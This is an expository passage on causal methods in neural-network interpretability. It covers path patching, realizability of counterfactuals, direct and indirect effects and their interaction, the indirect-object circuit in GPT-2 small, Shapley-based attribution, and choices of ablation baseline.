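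In a two-layer model with two such copying heads, the paths in this explanation accounted for 28.2% of the heads' effect on the model's errors. Adding paths that carry information about the same tokens through other first-layer heads raised the figure to 48.6%, and allowing the heads to match several recent tokens instead of one raised it to 55.2%. Adding paths for a separate behavior of one head, which repeats earlier tokens regardless of what preceded them, raised it to 73.5%.

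Each run behind these percentages is exact, but the claim that a short list of paths fully explains the behavior is approximate. That claim covers all the text the model might read, while Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues sampled 100,000 passages. They note that proving a correct hypothesis this way would require testing every possible input.

### Isolating a single path

A researcher who wants the effect of one path does not have to build the unrolled graph. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, a method whose name stands for "isolating path effects", follow the change along the path and leave everything else as it was. For a path a → b → c → output, where x with a subscript is a component's ordinary input, the steps are:

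- change in a's message: f_a(comparison input) − f_a(x_a)
- change in b's message: f_b(x_b + change from a) − f_b(x_b)
- change in c's message: f_c(x_c + change from b) − f_c(x_c)

The last change goes into the residual stream just before the output. To delete the path instead of giving it a comparison input, the researcher replaces the first term with zero.

In the example with doubling and squaring, the message from f₀ changes by 0 − 2 = −2. The input to f₁ drops from 3 to 1, so the message from f₁ changes by 1 − 9 = −8. The output is 12 − 8 = 4, the same as in the unrolled graph, and this method recomputes only two components.

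Edge patching, a more common method, replaces the value sent along one connection and lets the receiving component's new output affect everything downstream. Its score for a connection therefore combines the effects of all the paths that continue from there. This may be what a researcher wants when asking whether a connection matters at all, but it does not show which of those paths the information took.

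Finding the important paths is harder than measuring them. Brunello and colleagues search backwards from the output and extend a partial path only if its contribution exceeds a threshold. They assume that a complete path contributes no more than the partial path it extends. This assumption can fail when two continuations cancel each other, because the partial path's contribution may then fall below the threshold and the search drops both continuations.

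They tested the method on indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already worked out by hand which parts of GPT-2 small do this. The search recovered 97.5% of the components in that circuit but only 47.6% of its connections.

A public benchmark for circuit-finding methods scores how well the discovered circuits preserve the model's performance. On this task, IPE with comparison inputs scored 2.24 for GPT-2, close to the best result of 2.30. On Qwen-2.5, which has many more layers, it scored only 0.35, barely above the 0.28 of a random choice, while the best method scored 1.63. Brunello and colleagues suspect that their search found too few connections in the larger model. Because the score reflects the search, a low score is not evidence that the measured effect of any single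 path is wrong.

### Node, edge and path interventions

Path patching is a reinvention, for neural networks, of a distinction that statisticians had already drawn. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen arrange interventions in a hierarchy. A node intervention, such as activation patching, gives a variable one value for all its outgoing arrows. An edge intervention can give it a different value on each arrow, and a path intervention can give it a different value for each path that starts from it.

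In a population of patients, each step up the hierarchy needs stronger assumptions. Without hidden common causes, the results of node interventions are identifiable under independences that an experiment could check. Edge interventions generally also need cross-world independence. Path interventions that can't be rewritten as edge interventions are not identifiable even then, which *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2017) attributes to the recanting witness.

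Saved activations help so much because of the difference between the last two steps. Sending r = 0 to one component and r = 1 to another is an edge intervention with two chosen numbers. A path effect requires the two values that r would have had *for this unit* under each input. Nobody knows both values for a patient, but a researcher studying a network can look them up or compute them, which turns the path intervention into an edge intervention with known numbers.

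The unrolled graph copies every variable, while the separable treatments of Robins and colleagues correspond to a graph that splits only the treatment, with a separate treatment variable for each outgoing arrow. Splitting the treatment is not enough when there is a recanting witness, because the witness also needs two versions, which the unrolled graph provides. A programmer can write the unrolled graph and run it.

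### Which counterfactuals an experimenter can sample

In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) give a test for which counterfactual distributions can be sampled by experiment, although counterfactuals have long had a reputation for being untestable by definition. A distribution is realizable if an experimenter can draw samples from it through some sequence of physical actions, whatever the unknown functions in the causal graph are. These actions include selecting a unit at random, measuring a variable and randomising a variable. Some settings also allow an action they call counterfactual randomisation, which fixes the value that some of a variable's children receive without changing it for the others.

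Their example is a system that issues speeding tickets from camera footage. Auditors suspect that it penalises certain car colours directly, but colour may also affect speeding, for instance through how other drivers react to a red car. To separate these effects, the auditors need the system's decision for a car that looks red but was driven as it would have been had it been blue. Randomly assigning cars to drivers does not identify this quantity in their graph. But the auditors can film a blue car and change its colour to red in the video. The driving then responds to blue and the ticketing system to red, in a single real case.

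Such edits are limited by what Raghavan and Bareinboim call the fundamental constraint of experimentation, which is that a unit can go through each causal mechanism at most once. In their example, an antidote might reverse a drug's effects on a patient, but the patient may have developed a tolerance in the meantime. A second trial would then in effect be a trial on a different patient.

They derive a simple rule from this constraint. If the experimenter can edit every arrow separately, a counterfactual distribution is realizable exactly when the variables it mentions, together with everything that feeds into them, never include the same variable under two different conditions. The speeding example satisfies this rule because the driving and the ticketing are different mechanisms and each runs once. The path effect in the proof by Avin and colleagues violates it because R(0) and R(1) both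 feed into Y and one mechanism produces both.

The same rule implies that nobody can jointly sample one unit's outcomes under two different treatments. Statisticians usually assume this and call it the fundamental problem of causal inference. Raghavan and Bareinboim derive it from the once-only constraint, so it holds only where that constraint does.

Running a network with fixed weights does not change it, so the researcher can run a component on one input, restore the prompt and the random numbers, and run it on another input without the first run affecting the second. Without the once-only constraint, every counterfactual distribution over the network's own variables becomes realizable. The researcher draws a prompt, runs it under each condition in the question, and records all the results as one sample.

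Counterfactual samples are useful even when each mechanism runs only once. In another example from Raghavan and Bareinboim, a college uses one model to screen applicants for admission and another to screen them for financial aid. It wants to know whether applicants who pass the admission screening but fail the aid screening would still have failed the aid screening if they had been of another race. It can test this by sending the same application to the two models under names that suggest different races. In 1,000 simulations, classifiers trained on fairness measures from ordinary experiments discriminated by more than 5% in nearly half the cases, while those trained on the counterfactual measure almost never did.

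Realizability differs from identifiability because an experimenter may be able to calculate a quantity from other data without being able to sample it, as with the painkiller question in the AZT example. *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) studies which further counterfactuals become identifiable once the data include some counterfactual samples. Someone with full access to a network rarely needs such results, but someone with partial access might.

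Whether a counterfactual is realizable also depends on what the experimenter can do. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026), a study of agents that learn by intervening, lists the agent's abilities explicitly because a counterfactual can be mathematically well defined but impossible to realize experimentally. For example, a customer who uses a language model over the internet can change the prompt but not the activations. The path-specific effects inside the model have definite values, which the company running it could compute but the customer can't.

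### Whether the recanting witness carries over

Vaidvanathan and colleagues seem to contradict this. They write that the residual stream makes the recanting-witness condition hold for every component of a transformer, and cite the result that standard interventional experiments cannot recover a path's effect when this condition holds. Yet they also prove that four runs are enough to compute the effect through a component exactly.

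Both statements are correct, since one is about the shape of the graph and the other is about the evidence. Every component has a bypass, so the stream that feeds it is a witness, like r in the toy network. If each prompt could go through the network only once, nobody could recover the effect without further assumptions. But the same pair of prompts is used in all four runs: the ordinary comparison and clean runs, one denoising run and one noising run. For v in the toy network, the outputs are 0, 6, 1 and 2. The non-identifiability theorem doesn't apply here, because it assumes that such a set of outputs can't be obtained for one unit.

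The witness still matters because v interacts with what r carries on the bypass. Inserting the clean value of v into the comparison run raises the output by 1, while removing it from the clean run lowers the output by 4. Both numbers are exact, and no further experiment will show which one is "the" effect of the path, because "the effect through v" leaves unspecified what the bypass should carry. This differs from medicine, where a recanting witness makes a well-defined question unidentified.

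Joshi and colleagues object more broadly that counterfactual claims about what a model would have done on the same prompt "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". But in their refusal example, they accept that evidence can support the claim that a change in the activations would have caused a refusal *in this run*, though not the claim that the same change would work on other prompts.

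The general statement is too strong for a single recorded run, because a researcher can repeat that run with the change made. Joshi and colleagues describe identifiability as relative to the available interactions. They give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Repeating a run is an interaction of this kind, and medicine has no equivalent.

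Their warning does apply to several claims that often accompany such an experiment. The rerun does not establish that the change would work on untried prompts, that the edited activations represent the concept of refusal, or that they are the only mechanism behind refusal.

Usually, many different changes would have caused a refusal. In the toy network with x = 1, the output falls from 6 to 2 if the researcher sets v to 0, or if they send r = 0 on the direct connection and set v to 1.25. The researcher can verify each answer by experiment, but needs a further criterion, such as the smallest change, to choose between them.

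### Conditions for an exact answer

The argument so far has relied on three conditions: deterministic execution, recorded noise and a fixed graph. Real software can break each of them.

**Deterministic execution.** Computers round arithmetic results, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. Graphics processors may change the order of addition from run to run, for instance when they process a different number of prompts together. The differences are usually far smaller than the effects researchers study, but they can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores ranks first. A simple check is to patch a component with its own activation from an ordinary run of the same prompt, which should leave the output unchanged.

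**Recorded noise.** If the network draws random numbers during a run, the researcher has to save and reuse them. Saving the random seed is not always enough, because an edit may change how many numbers the program draws, and every later step then gets a different number. Storing each draw with the step that used it avoids this. If the draws are lost, U is hidden again and the two-model proof applies again. A later section discusses which draws should stay the same after an edit when a model samples text token by token.

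Some language models contain many components, called experts, and run only a few of them for each token. An edit early in such a model can change which experts run later, so a path may exist in the edited run but not the original, or the reverse. Researchers can keep the graph fixed by including every expert in it for every run, setting the output of unselected experts to zero, and treating the selection of experts as a variable.

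The graph also has to be stated, because different graphs can compute the same function. In the toy network, v always equals r, so a programmer could delete v and write y = 3r + 3·relu(2r − 1). The new program gives the same output for every input (0 when x is 0 and 6 when x is 1) but has no path through v.

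## How much of an effect belongs to one component when components interact

The exact effects of a network's paths need not add up to its total effect. In the toy network, the total effect is 6, but changing only the path through v has an effect of 1, and changing only the direct connection from r to y has an effect of 2. The other 3 appears only when both paths change, because the relu term stays at 0 unless r and v are both 1.

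Four runs provide everything a researcher needs to describe the role of v:

| Run | r on the direct connection | v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison run, Y(a′) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoising run, Y(a′, M(a)) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Noising run, Y(a, M(a′)) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Clean run, Y(a) | 1 | 1 | 6 |

These outputs give five quantities:

- total effect: TE = Y(a) − Y(a′) = 6
- pure indirect effect: PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′) = 1
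- pure direct effect: PDE = Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′) = 2
- natural indirect effect: NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) = 4
- interaction: INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′) = 3

The PIE and the NIE both correctly answer how much of the 6 belongs to v, but under different interpretations of the question. The PIE is how much v adds to the output when everything else keeps its comparison value, and the NIE is how much the output drops when only v returns to its comparison value.

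Interaction can account for an entire effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates proteins in the body and then attacks a disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins have any benefit without the other, so the pure direct and pure indirect effects are both zero.

### Why noising and denoising measure different quantities

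Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the same decomposition holds for any component of a transformer:

TE = PIE + PDE + INT

The proof treats the output as a function of the component's own contribution to the residual stream and everything that bypasses the component. Denoising changes the component's contribution while the bypass carries comparison values, and gives the PIE. Noising changes the contribution while the bypass carries clean values, and gives the NIE, which equals PIE + INT. The effect measured by noising therefore includes the full interaction.

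This is easy to miss because the terminology varies. Pearl used "natural indirect effect" for what this section calls the PIE, while much of the interpretability literature uses "indirect effect" for the noising result. For example, the survey by Mueller and colleagues defines it as the change in output from replacing one component's value in a normal run.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe the PIE as the effect that flows exclusively through the component, but its value depends on which input serves as the baseline. If the toy network's input changes from 1 to 0 instead, the total effect is −6, the pure effect through v is −4, the pure direct effect is −5, and the interaction is still 3. The pure effect through v is now the same size as the earlier NIE, which included the interaction. Since choosing a baseline is part of choosing the question, calling the PIE pure can't settle whether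 it, rather than the NIE, is v's true contribution.

### Interaction as curvature

The size of the interaction depends on how much the network's activations differ between the two inputs and on how nonlinear the later layers are. Let Ψ be the function that maps the residual stream just after M to the output. When the input changes from a′ to a, M's contribution to the stream changes by δ_M and the bypass changes by δ_B. The four runs include neither change, only δ_M, only δ_B, or both, so the four values of the stream are the corners of a parallelogram.

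The PIE is the change in Ψ along one edge of this parallelogram, and the NIE is the change along the opposite edge. If Ψ has the same slope on both edges, the two are equal. INT is the difference between them, which comes from the slope changing on the way across. For smooth Ψ, Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive:

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram. This also limits how large the interaction can be:

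|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · (largest curvature of Ψ on the parallelogram)

The toy network's relu has no second derivative at its corner, but INT can still be defined from the four runs. A smooth function with the same four outputs is y = 2r + v + 3rv. Its mixed second derivative is 3 everywhere and both moves have length 1, so INT is 3. If the comparison input were 0.5 instead of 0, both moves would be half as long and INT would fall to a quarter of that, 0.75. The usual parts of current transformers are smooth, so the formula applies to them.

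The interaction is zero if changing the input leaves either the component or its bypass unchanged. It is also zero if the effects of the change in the component and the change in the bypass add, as they do when the later layers are linear apart from a constant.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all attention heads in several models by NIE and by PIE and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. For GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 on a subject-verb agreement task in which the two prompts differ by a single word. It was 0.603 on a test of gender bias and 0.513 on Greater-Than, where the model must complete a year so that it is later than one already mentioned. For GPT-2 XL, a larger model, the correlation on Greater-Than was only 0.10.

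These tasks differ in many ways besides how similar their prompts are. The best evidence that prompt similarity matters comes from one task in one model, where only the comparison prompts changed. The correlation was 0.919 when the comparison prompt swapped two names and 0.509 when it replaced all the names.

Interaction is rare in transformers built by the compiler Tracr, which researchers use to test their methods. Tracr turns a hand-written program into transformer weights, so the correct explanation is known in advance. It stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation receives only the variables it needs, so the effects of a component and its bypass usually add. In 99 of 129 compiled programs, INT was below 10⁻⁵ for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero for nearly half the cases in which patching the component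 changed the output. A method that ignores interaction can therefore do well on such a benchmark and fail on a trained language model.

### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

Most of what researchers know about interaction in a trained model comes from the circuit GPT-2 small uses for indirect object identification (IOI). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied this circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild*. In the earlier example, the prompt mentions Mary once and John twice, and the model has to name Mary as the person who receives a drink from John. The researchers measured performance by the logit difference, which is the correct name's score minus the other name's. Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

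The model can solve the task by finding all the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and producing the one that is left. Wang and colleagues traced this procedure to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups:

- **Duplicate Token heads** (3) attend from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name has occurred before.
- **Previous Token heads** (2) and **Induction heads** (4) produce a similar signal together, using a record of which token came before which.
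- **S-Inhibition heads** (4) carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the attention that later heads pay to "John".
- **Name Mover heads** (3) attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.
- **Negative Name Mover heads** (2) lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this helps the model avoid confident mistakes.
- **Backup Name Mover heads** (8) mostly take over the copying when the Name Mover heads are gone.

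Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads through an experiment meant as a check. They removed all three Name Mover heads at once by replacing their activations with averages over other sentences, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. With those heads still removed, they searched the network for heads that had begun to affect the output directly, and kept the eight with the largest influence. They suspect that dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, made the model robust to such removals, but they did not test this.

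Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured PIE, NIE and INT for every head on 1,000 pairs of prompts. Each comparison prompt had the same sentence structure as the clean one but three unrelated names, so no name was repeated. The table gives averages for six heads, in units of logit difference. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting both from 0.

| Head | Group | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
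| L9H9 | Name Mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L9H6 | Name Mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L10H10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 |
| L8H6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| L10H7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

Of the 144 heads, L9H9 ranks first by PIE but twelfth by NIE, while L8H6 ranks first by NIE but 133rd by PIE. A researcher who used only one kind of patching would call one of these heads the most important and could dismiss the other.

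Inserting the clean output of the Name Mover head L9H9 into the comparison run has a large effect because nothing else there supplies the name "Mary". In the clean run, the rest of the network does almost as well without L9H9. Four of the backup heads behave much like Name Movers and, like L9H9, have negative INT. They rank between 4th and 12th by PIE but between 15th and 128th by NIE, so a search that keeps the heads with the highest NIE would miss some of them.

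The heads that detect the repeated name have almost no effect in the comparison run, where no name is repeated. That prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so directing attention from one of its names to another can't favour "Mary" over "John". In the clean run, the Name Mover heads depend on this signal, and removing L5H5 reduces the preference for "Mary" over "John" more than removing L9H9 does. L5H5 is the only one of the nine Duplicate Token, Previous Token and Induction heads among the 26 heads with the highest PIE, and it ranks 19th. All nine are among the 26 heads with the highest NIE.

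The Negative Name Mover heads lower the correct answer's score in both runs, but L10H7 lowers it less in the clean run, so its INT is positive.

These figures are averages over prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the PIE across prompt pairs was larger than the absolute value of its mean. A head's profile in the table may therefore poorly describe what the head does on any particular sentence.

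### Interactions among several components

Researchers rarely stop at one component. They usually use individual scores to choose a circuit, and then remove the circuit or everything outside it. If C is a set of components and Y(C) is the output of the clean run with all of them patched to their comparison values, the loss is:

Y(∅) − Y(C) = sum of the NIEs of the components in C + sum of xINT(T) over all subsets T of C with at least two members

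The cross-interaction xINT(T) is the part of the loss that appears only when all the components in T are patched together. For two components A and B, it is Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(A, B) − Y(∅). This equals the change in either component's NIE when the other is patched. A circuit of 26 heads has 67,108,837 such terms, and scores for single heads include none of them.

Interactions between heads can together be large enough that patching more heads does less damage. Patching the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The full set did less damage than the circuit alone on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. This happened because the effect of the other 118 heads depends on whether the circuit is intact. With the circuit intact, patching them lowered the logit difference by 1.44, so they favoured the correct name. With the circuit already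 patched, patching them *raised* it by 1.08, so they favoured the wrong name. The cross-interaction between the two groups is −2.52.

INT measures how a head interacts with the whole rest of the network, so it doesn't show which part is involved. A negative INT suggests that a head duplicates work done elsewhere, and cross-interactions can test whether that work is done by the Name Movers. If the four backup heads that behave like Name Movers duplicated them, their NIE should grow when the Name Movers are patched, but for three of the four it barely changes. The same patching raises the NIE of L10H2 from 0.05 to 0.31, though its INT is only −0.07, and switches L11H2 from harming the task (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24).

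The sign of INT can be equally ambiguous. Induction heads and Negative Name Mover heads both have positive INT, but they relate to the S-Inhibition heads in opposite ways. The Induction heads send a signal through the S-Inhibition heads, so removing one makes the other matter less. For example, the cross-interaction between the Induction head L5H5 and the S-Inhibition head L8H6 is −0.503. The Negative Name Mover heads do harm only when the S-Inhibition heads have directed them to the right name. Removing L8H6 reduces the harm done by the Negative Name Mover head L10H7 from 1.25 to 0.62.

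A similar problem arises for MLPs in the Greater-Than task. The performance loss is 0.374 from removing the MLP in layer 1 and 0.517 from removing the one in layer 2, but removing both gives a loss of 1.107, more than the sum of the two separate losses. An earlier study had described the first few MLPs as a chain in which most of them rely on those before them, but it had not removed them in combination, so it could not have shown that these two partly compensate for each other.

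Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a completely dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when removed from the intact network. No score based on these measurements can tell the two apart, so single-head measurements can't find every backup. In the terms used above, the question of which one is the backup is unidentified by evidence from the intact network, but it has a definite answer, which a further experiment reveals.

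Gong and colleagues' method removes a known group of heads and ranks every other head by how much its effect grows. This growth reflects all interactions, of every order, between the head and the removed group, so they don't have to be listed. On the IOI task, a randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact network. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage, their method's figure fell to about 40%, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the network is disrupted.

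### Dividing the effect by an order of changes

More experiments can show which components interact and by how much, but they cannot determine how to divide the interaction effect among those components, so a researcher who wants to give each one a share needs a rule.

One rule is to change the paths one at a time and credit each path with the resulting change in output. In the toy network, changing v first credits v with 1 and the direct connection with 5. Changing the direct connection first credits it with 2 and v with 4. The shares add up to 6 in either order because the path changed last gets the whole interaction.

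With one mediator there are only these two orders. Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2015) worked out how quickly the number grows in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*. If there are two mediators and the first affects the second, there are four paths from treatment to outcome: through neither, through only the first, through only the second, and through both. The effect of each path has eight versions, depending on which of the other three have already changed. Choosing one version for each path gives 4,096 sums, but only 24 equal the total effect, one for each order in which the four paths can be changed.

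For n mediators in sequence, there are 2ⁿ paths and (2ⁿ)! ways to order them, which is 40,320 orders for three mediators and about 21 trillion for four. Ordering GPT-2 small's 144 heads instead of its paths still leaves 144! orders, a number with 250 digits. In medicine, many of these effects are also unidentifiable, for the reasons Avin and colleagues gave. In a network, a researcher can compute the exact division of the effect for any chosen order, but computing it does not settle which order to use.

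The number of orders matters only if the interactions are large. Daniel and colleagues applied their method to 1,275 Russian men and estimated that heavy drinking raised systolic blood pressure by 7.63 mmHg. They divided this effect among paths through body mass index, a liver enzyme, both, and neither (the direct path). The estimate for the enzyme alone ranged from 2.85 to 3.10 across its eight versions, and the estimate for the direct path ranged from 5.07 to 5.25, so any order would have led to the same conclusion. For L9H9, by contrast, the two possible orders give 0.294 and 2.575.

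The reason to choose a particular order is usually practical. Daniel and colleagues suggest that when a new treatment is compared with a standard one, the most natural versions of a path's effect hold all other paths at the standard treatment. Similarly, an engineer who plans to remove one head from a working model wants to know the loss in the clean run. If the engineer plans to remove several heads in a fixed sequence, the effects can be credited in that sequence. Without such a purpose, nothing in the network makes one path come first, since the order of crediting is not the order in which the layers run.

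Using the pure version of every effect avoids choosing an order, but the pure effects may not add up to the total. In the toy network they are 1 and 2, which sum to 3, while the total effect is 6. The pure effect of v is therefore a third of the sum but only a sixth of the total. Daniel and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier method that reported each path's pure effect as a proportion of the sum of the pure effects.

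### Averaging over all orders

A second rule avoids picking an order by averaging over all of them. The average is the Shapley value, which comes from a 1953 solution to the problem of dividing the winnings of a team among its members. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026), which uses it to credit attention heads with the accuracy of a classifier, writes it as:

φ(k) = (1/m!) · Σ [f(P ∪ {k}) − f(P)]

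The sum runs over all m! orders of the m components, P is the set of components that come before k in a given order, and f is the result a set of components produces together. For the toy network, v gets (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 and the direct connection gets (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5. Each value is the component's pure effect plus half of the interaction.

This rule follows from requirements that many people find reasonable. *Mechanist* (2026), a paper on automating interpretability research, lists the three that characterise Shapley values in SHAP, a popular method for explaining predictions. Local accuracy means that the shares add up to the result being explained. Missingness means that an absent feature gets no credit. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every context, its share does not fall. Averaging over orders also treats all components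 alike, whereas using any single order favours some over others.

Anyone who accepts the requirements has to accept the division, but no fact about the network forces anyone to accept them. The division also depends on what counts as a component. Suppose an effect of 3 appears only when three heads change together. Each head gets a share of 1, so two of them get 2 in total. If a researcher treats those two heads as one component, the effect is split between two components, and the pair gets 1.5.

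Daniel and colleagues arrived at the same kind of average for their 24 divisions. Each path's effect gets a weight of 1/4 when none or all of the other paths have changed, and 1/12 in each of the six intermediate cases. These are the Shapley weights for four players. With one mediator, they note, the average matches what a particular randomised experiment would measure, but they know of no similarly intuitive meaning for two or more. They recommend also reporting how much the versions vary, because the average alone doesn't show this.

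An average can hide the fact that a component helps in one setting and hurts in another. Adding the Name Mover head L9H6 to the comparison run improves the logit difference by 1.085 (its PIE), but removing it from the intact model also improves the logit difference, by 0.473 (its NIE is −0.473). The average of the PIE and NIE is 0.306, a modest positive contribution. That figure is calculated correctly, but it would mislead someone deciding whether to remove the head.

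Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, average the effect of patching over many sets of heads, sometimes holding later heads at their original values so that they can't compensate. Scored on their own, the backup heads outrank the Name Movers on the IOI task, 0.74 to 0.14. Under the averaged score, the Name Movers lead 1.16 to 0.60. The second ranking agrees with the usual account of the circuit, but both are correct for the interventions they describe.

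One version of this method scores a head by comparing random sets that contain it with random sets of the same size that do not. Unlike the Shapley value, this score can be nonzero for a head that has no effect. The more practical version trains a program to find sets whose removal does the most damage. Across 15 combinations of models and tasks, its rankings scored 0.65 for how much of the behaviour disappeared when the top heads were removed, compared with 0.64 for ranking heads by their individual NIE. Accounting for sets changed the order of particular heads but made little difference to this overall score. The gain was clearer on Llama-3.1-8B, the largest of the three models.

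### Reporting the interaction instead of dividing it

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that the interaction should stay in the results because it is information about how a component works. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), who defend the same position in medicine in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*.

Ikram and VanderWeele compare two ways a risk factor can lead to disease. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, which can lead to cancer, but the inflammation heals if the reflux stops. In their simplified account, the damage causes disease only while the risk factor persists, so the effect is all interaction. Radiation can permanently damage the reproductive organs, and the damage then causes infertility whether or not the exposure continues, so the effect is purely indirect. A single figure for "the effect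 through the damage" would not distinguish the two cases, though a doctor would want to know which one a patient has, because removing the risk factor helps only if the damage is reversible.

The heads of the IOI circuit differ in a similar way. L9H9 carries a name that affects the output even in an unrelated sentence, while L5H5 carries a signal that is useful only when the rest of the network is processing the same sentence. This difference appears in their PIE and INT, but dividing the interaction would reduce each head's two values to one number, and many different pairs of values give the same number.

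Reporting PIE, PDE and INT for single components takes little compute, because all components share the same clean and comparison runs and each needs only two more, one in each direction. Readers can use these three numbers to calculate the share for whichever order they prefer, or the Shapley average. They also get the interaction, which they could not recover from a single share.

Researchers cannot report every interaction among sets of components, so they have to choose which to measure. Wang and colleagues could choose sensibly because they already had a hypothesis about what each group of heads did. Vaidyanathan and colleagues relied on those groups to interpret their own results, and they caution that other models may not divide so neatly into parts with distinct functions. When many components share the same work, an interaction between two of them may reflect a mixture of several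 roles, which would make its value much harder to explain even though it would still be exact.

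## Choosing the comparison input, and activations that no input produces

Every quantity in the last section depends on the comparison input a′, so the question of what a component contributes is underspecified until someone chooses that input. In medicine, the alternative to a new drug is often a placebo or the standard drug, and doctors have practical reasons for choosing it. For a network, the alternative is another entire prompt, which the researcher writes.

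Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A researcher could compare it with

- the same sentence with "John and Mary" at the start, which changes the order of the names but not the answer,
- the same sentence with "Mary gave" instead of "John gave", which changes the answer to "John", or
- the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name occurs twice.

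A component that copies the answer to the end of the sentence does nearly the same thing on both prompts of the first pair, so patching it changes little there, but the second pair reveals it. None of the pairs reveals a component that recognises the general form of the sentence, because all four prompts share that form. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, notes that the comparison prompt essentially defines the task. The interaction also tends to be smaller when the prompts are similar.

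### Four replacements for one activation

Some replacements do not come from a single partner prompt. Resampling takes the component's activation from a randomly chosen prompt, and the researcher averages the results over many draws. (Some papers also use "resampling" for paired prompts.) Mean ablation inserts the component's average activation over a set of prompts, and zero ablation inserts zero.

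In the toy network, these methods can disagree completely. Suppose x is −1, 1 or 3 equally often, the clean input is 1, and its partner is −1. If the researcher leaves r at 1 and replaces only v, the output is 2 + v + 3·relu(v), which is 6 at the clean value v = 1.

| Replacement | v becomes | Output | Drop in output | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired prompt | −1 | 1 | 5 | What if v behaved as it does on this other prompt? |
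| Resampling | −1, 1 or 3 | 7 on average | −1 | What if v carried no information about the current prompt? |
| Mean | 1 | 6 | 0 | What if v always had its average value? |
| Zero | 0 | 2 | 4 | What if someone deleted v? |

Mean ablation gives 0 because the clean activation equals the average. Resampling gives a negative number because inserting 3 raises the output by 8, while inserting −1 lowers it by only 5. If the later computation were linear in v, the two methods would give the same result.

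Zero ablation makes sense for an engineer who plans to remove the component, but it is harder to defend as a baseline for the component's ordinary role. None of the three inputs makes v equal to 0, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) makes an exception for units whose default value is zero, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of many features, most of them inactive at any time.

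Mean ablation requires choosing which prompts to average over. Mueller describes an average over general text, while *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* averages over the task's comparison prompts. If those prompts share a sentence template, their average still contains the template's contribution, which the rest of the network can use. Other methods insert the constant that harms the network's performance least, or add random noise to the prompt's encoding.

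These choices matter for real circuits. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-examined the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found. It measured faithfulness, which is how much of the network's performance survives when a researcher ablates everything outside the circuit. Faithfulness was lower under resampling than under mean ablation, but the difference was statistically significant only for ablated components, not for ablated connections. Under mean ablation, faithfulness rose with the number of prompts in the average. If the original researchers had used another method, they might have found a different circuit and inferred a different algorithm.

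### States that no single input yields

In an ordinary run of the toy network, v always equals r. The noising run combines v = 0 with r = 1 on the direct connection, which no ordinary run does. Most patching experiments create mixtures of this kind.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that such mixtures are hard to avoid when patching only some coordinates of an activation. Suppose a layer's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Patching is certain to stay within the natural activations only if every combination of the values each coordinate naturally takes is itself a natural activation.

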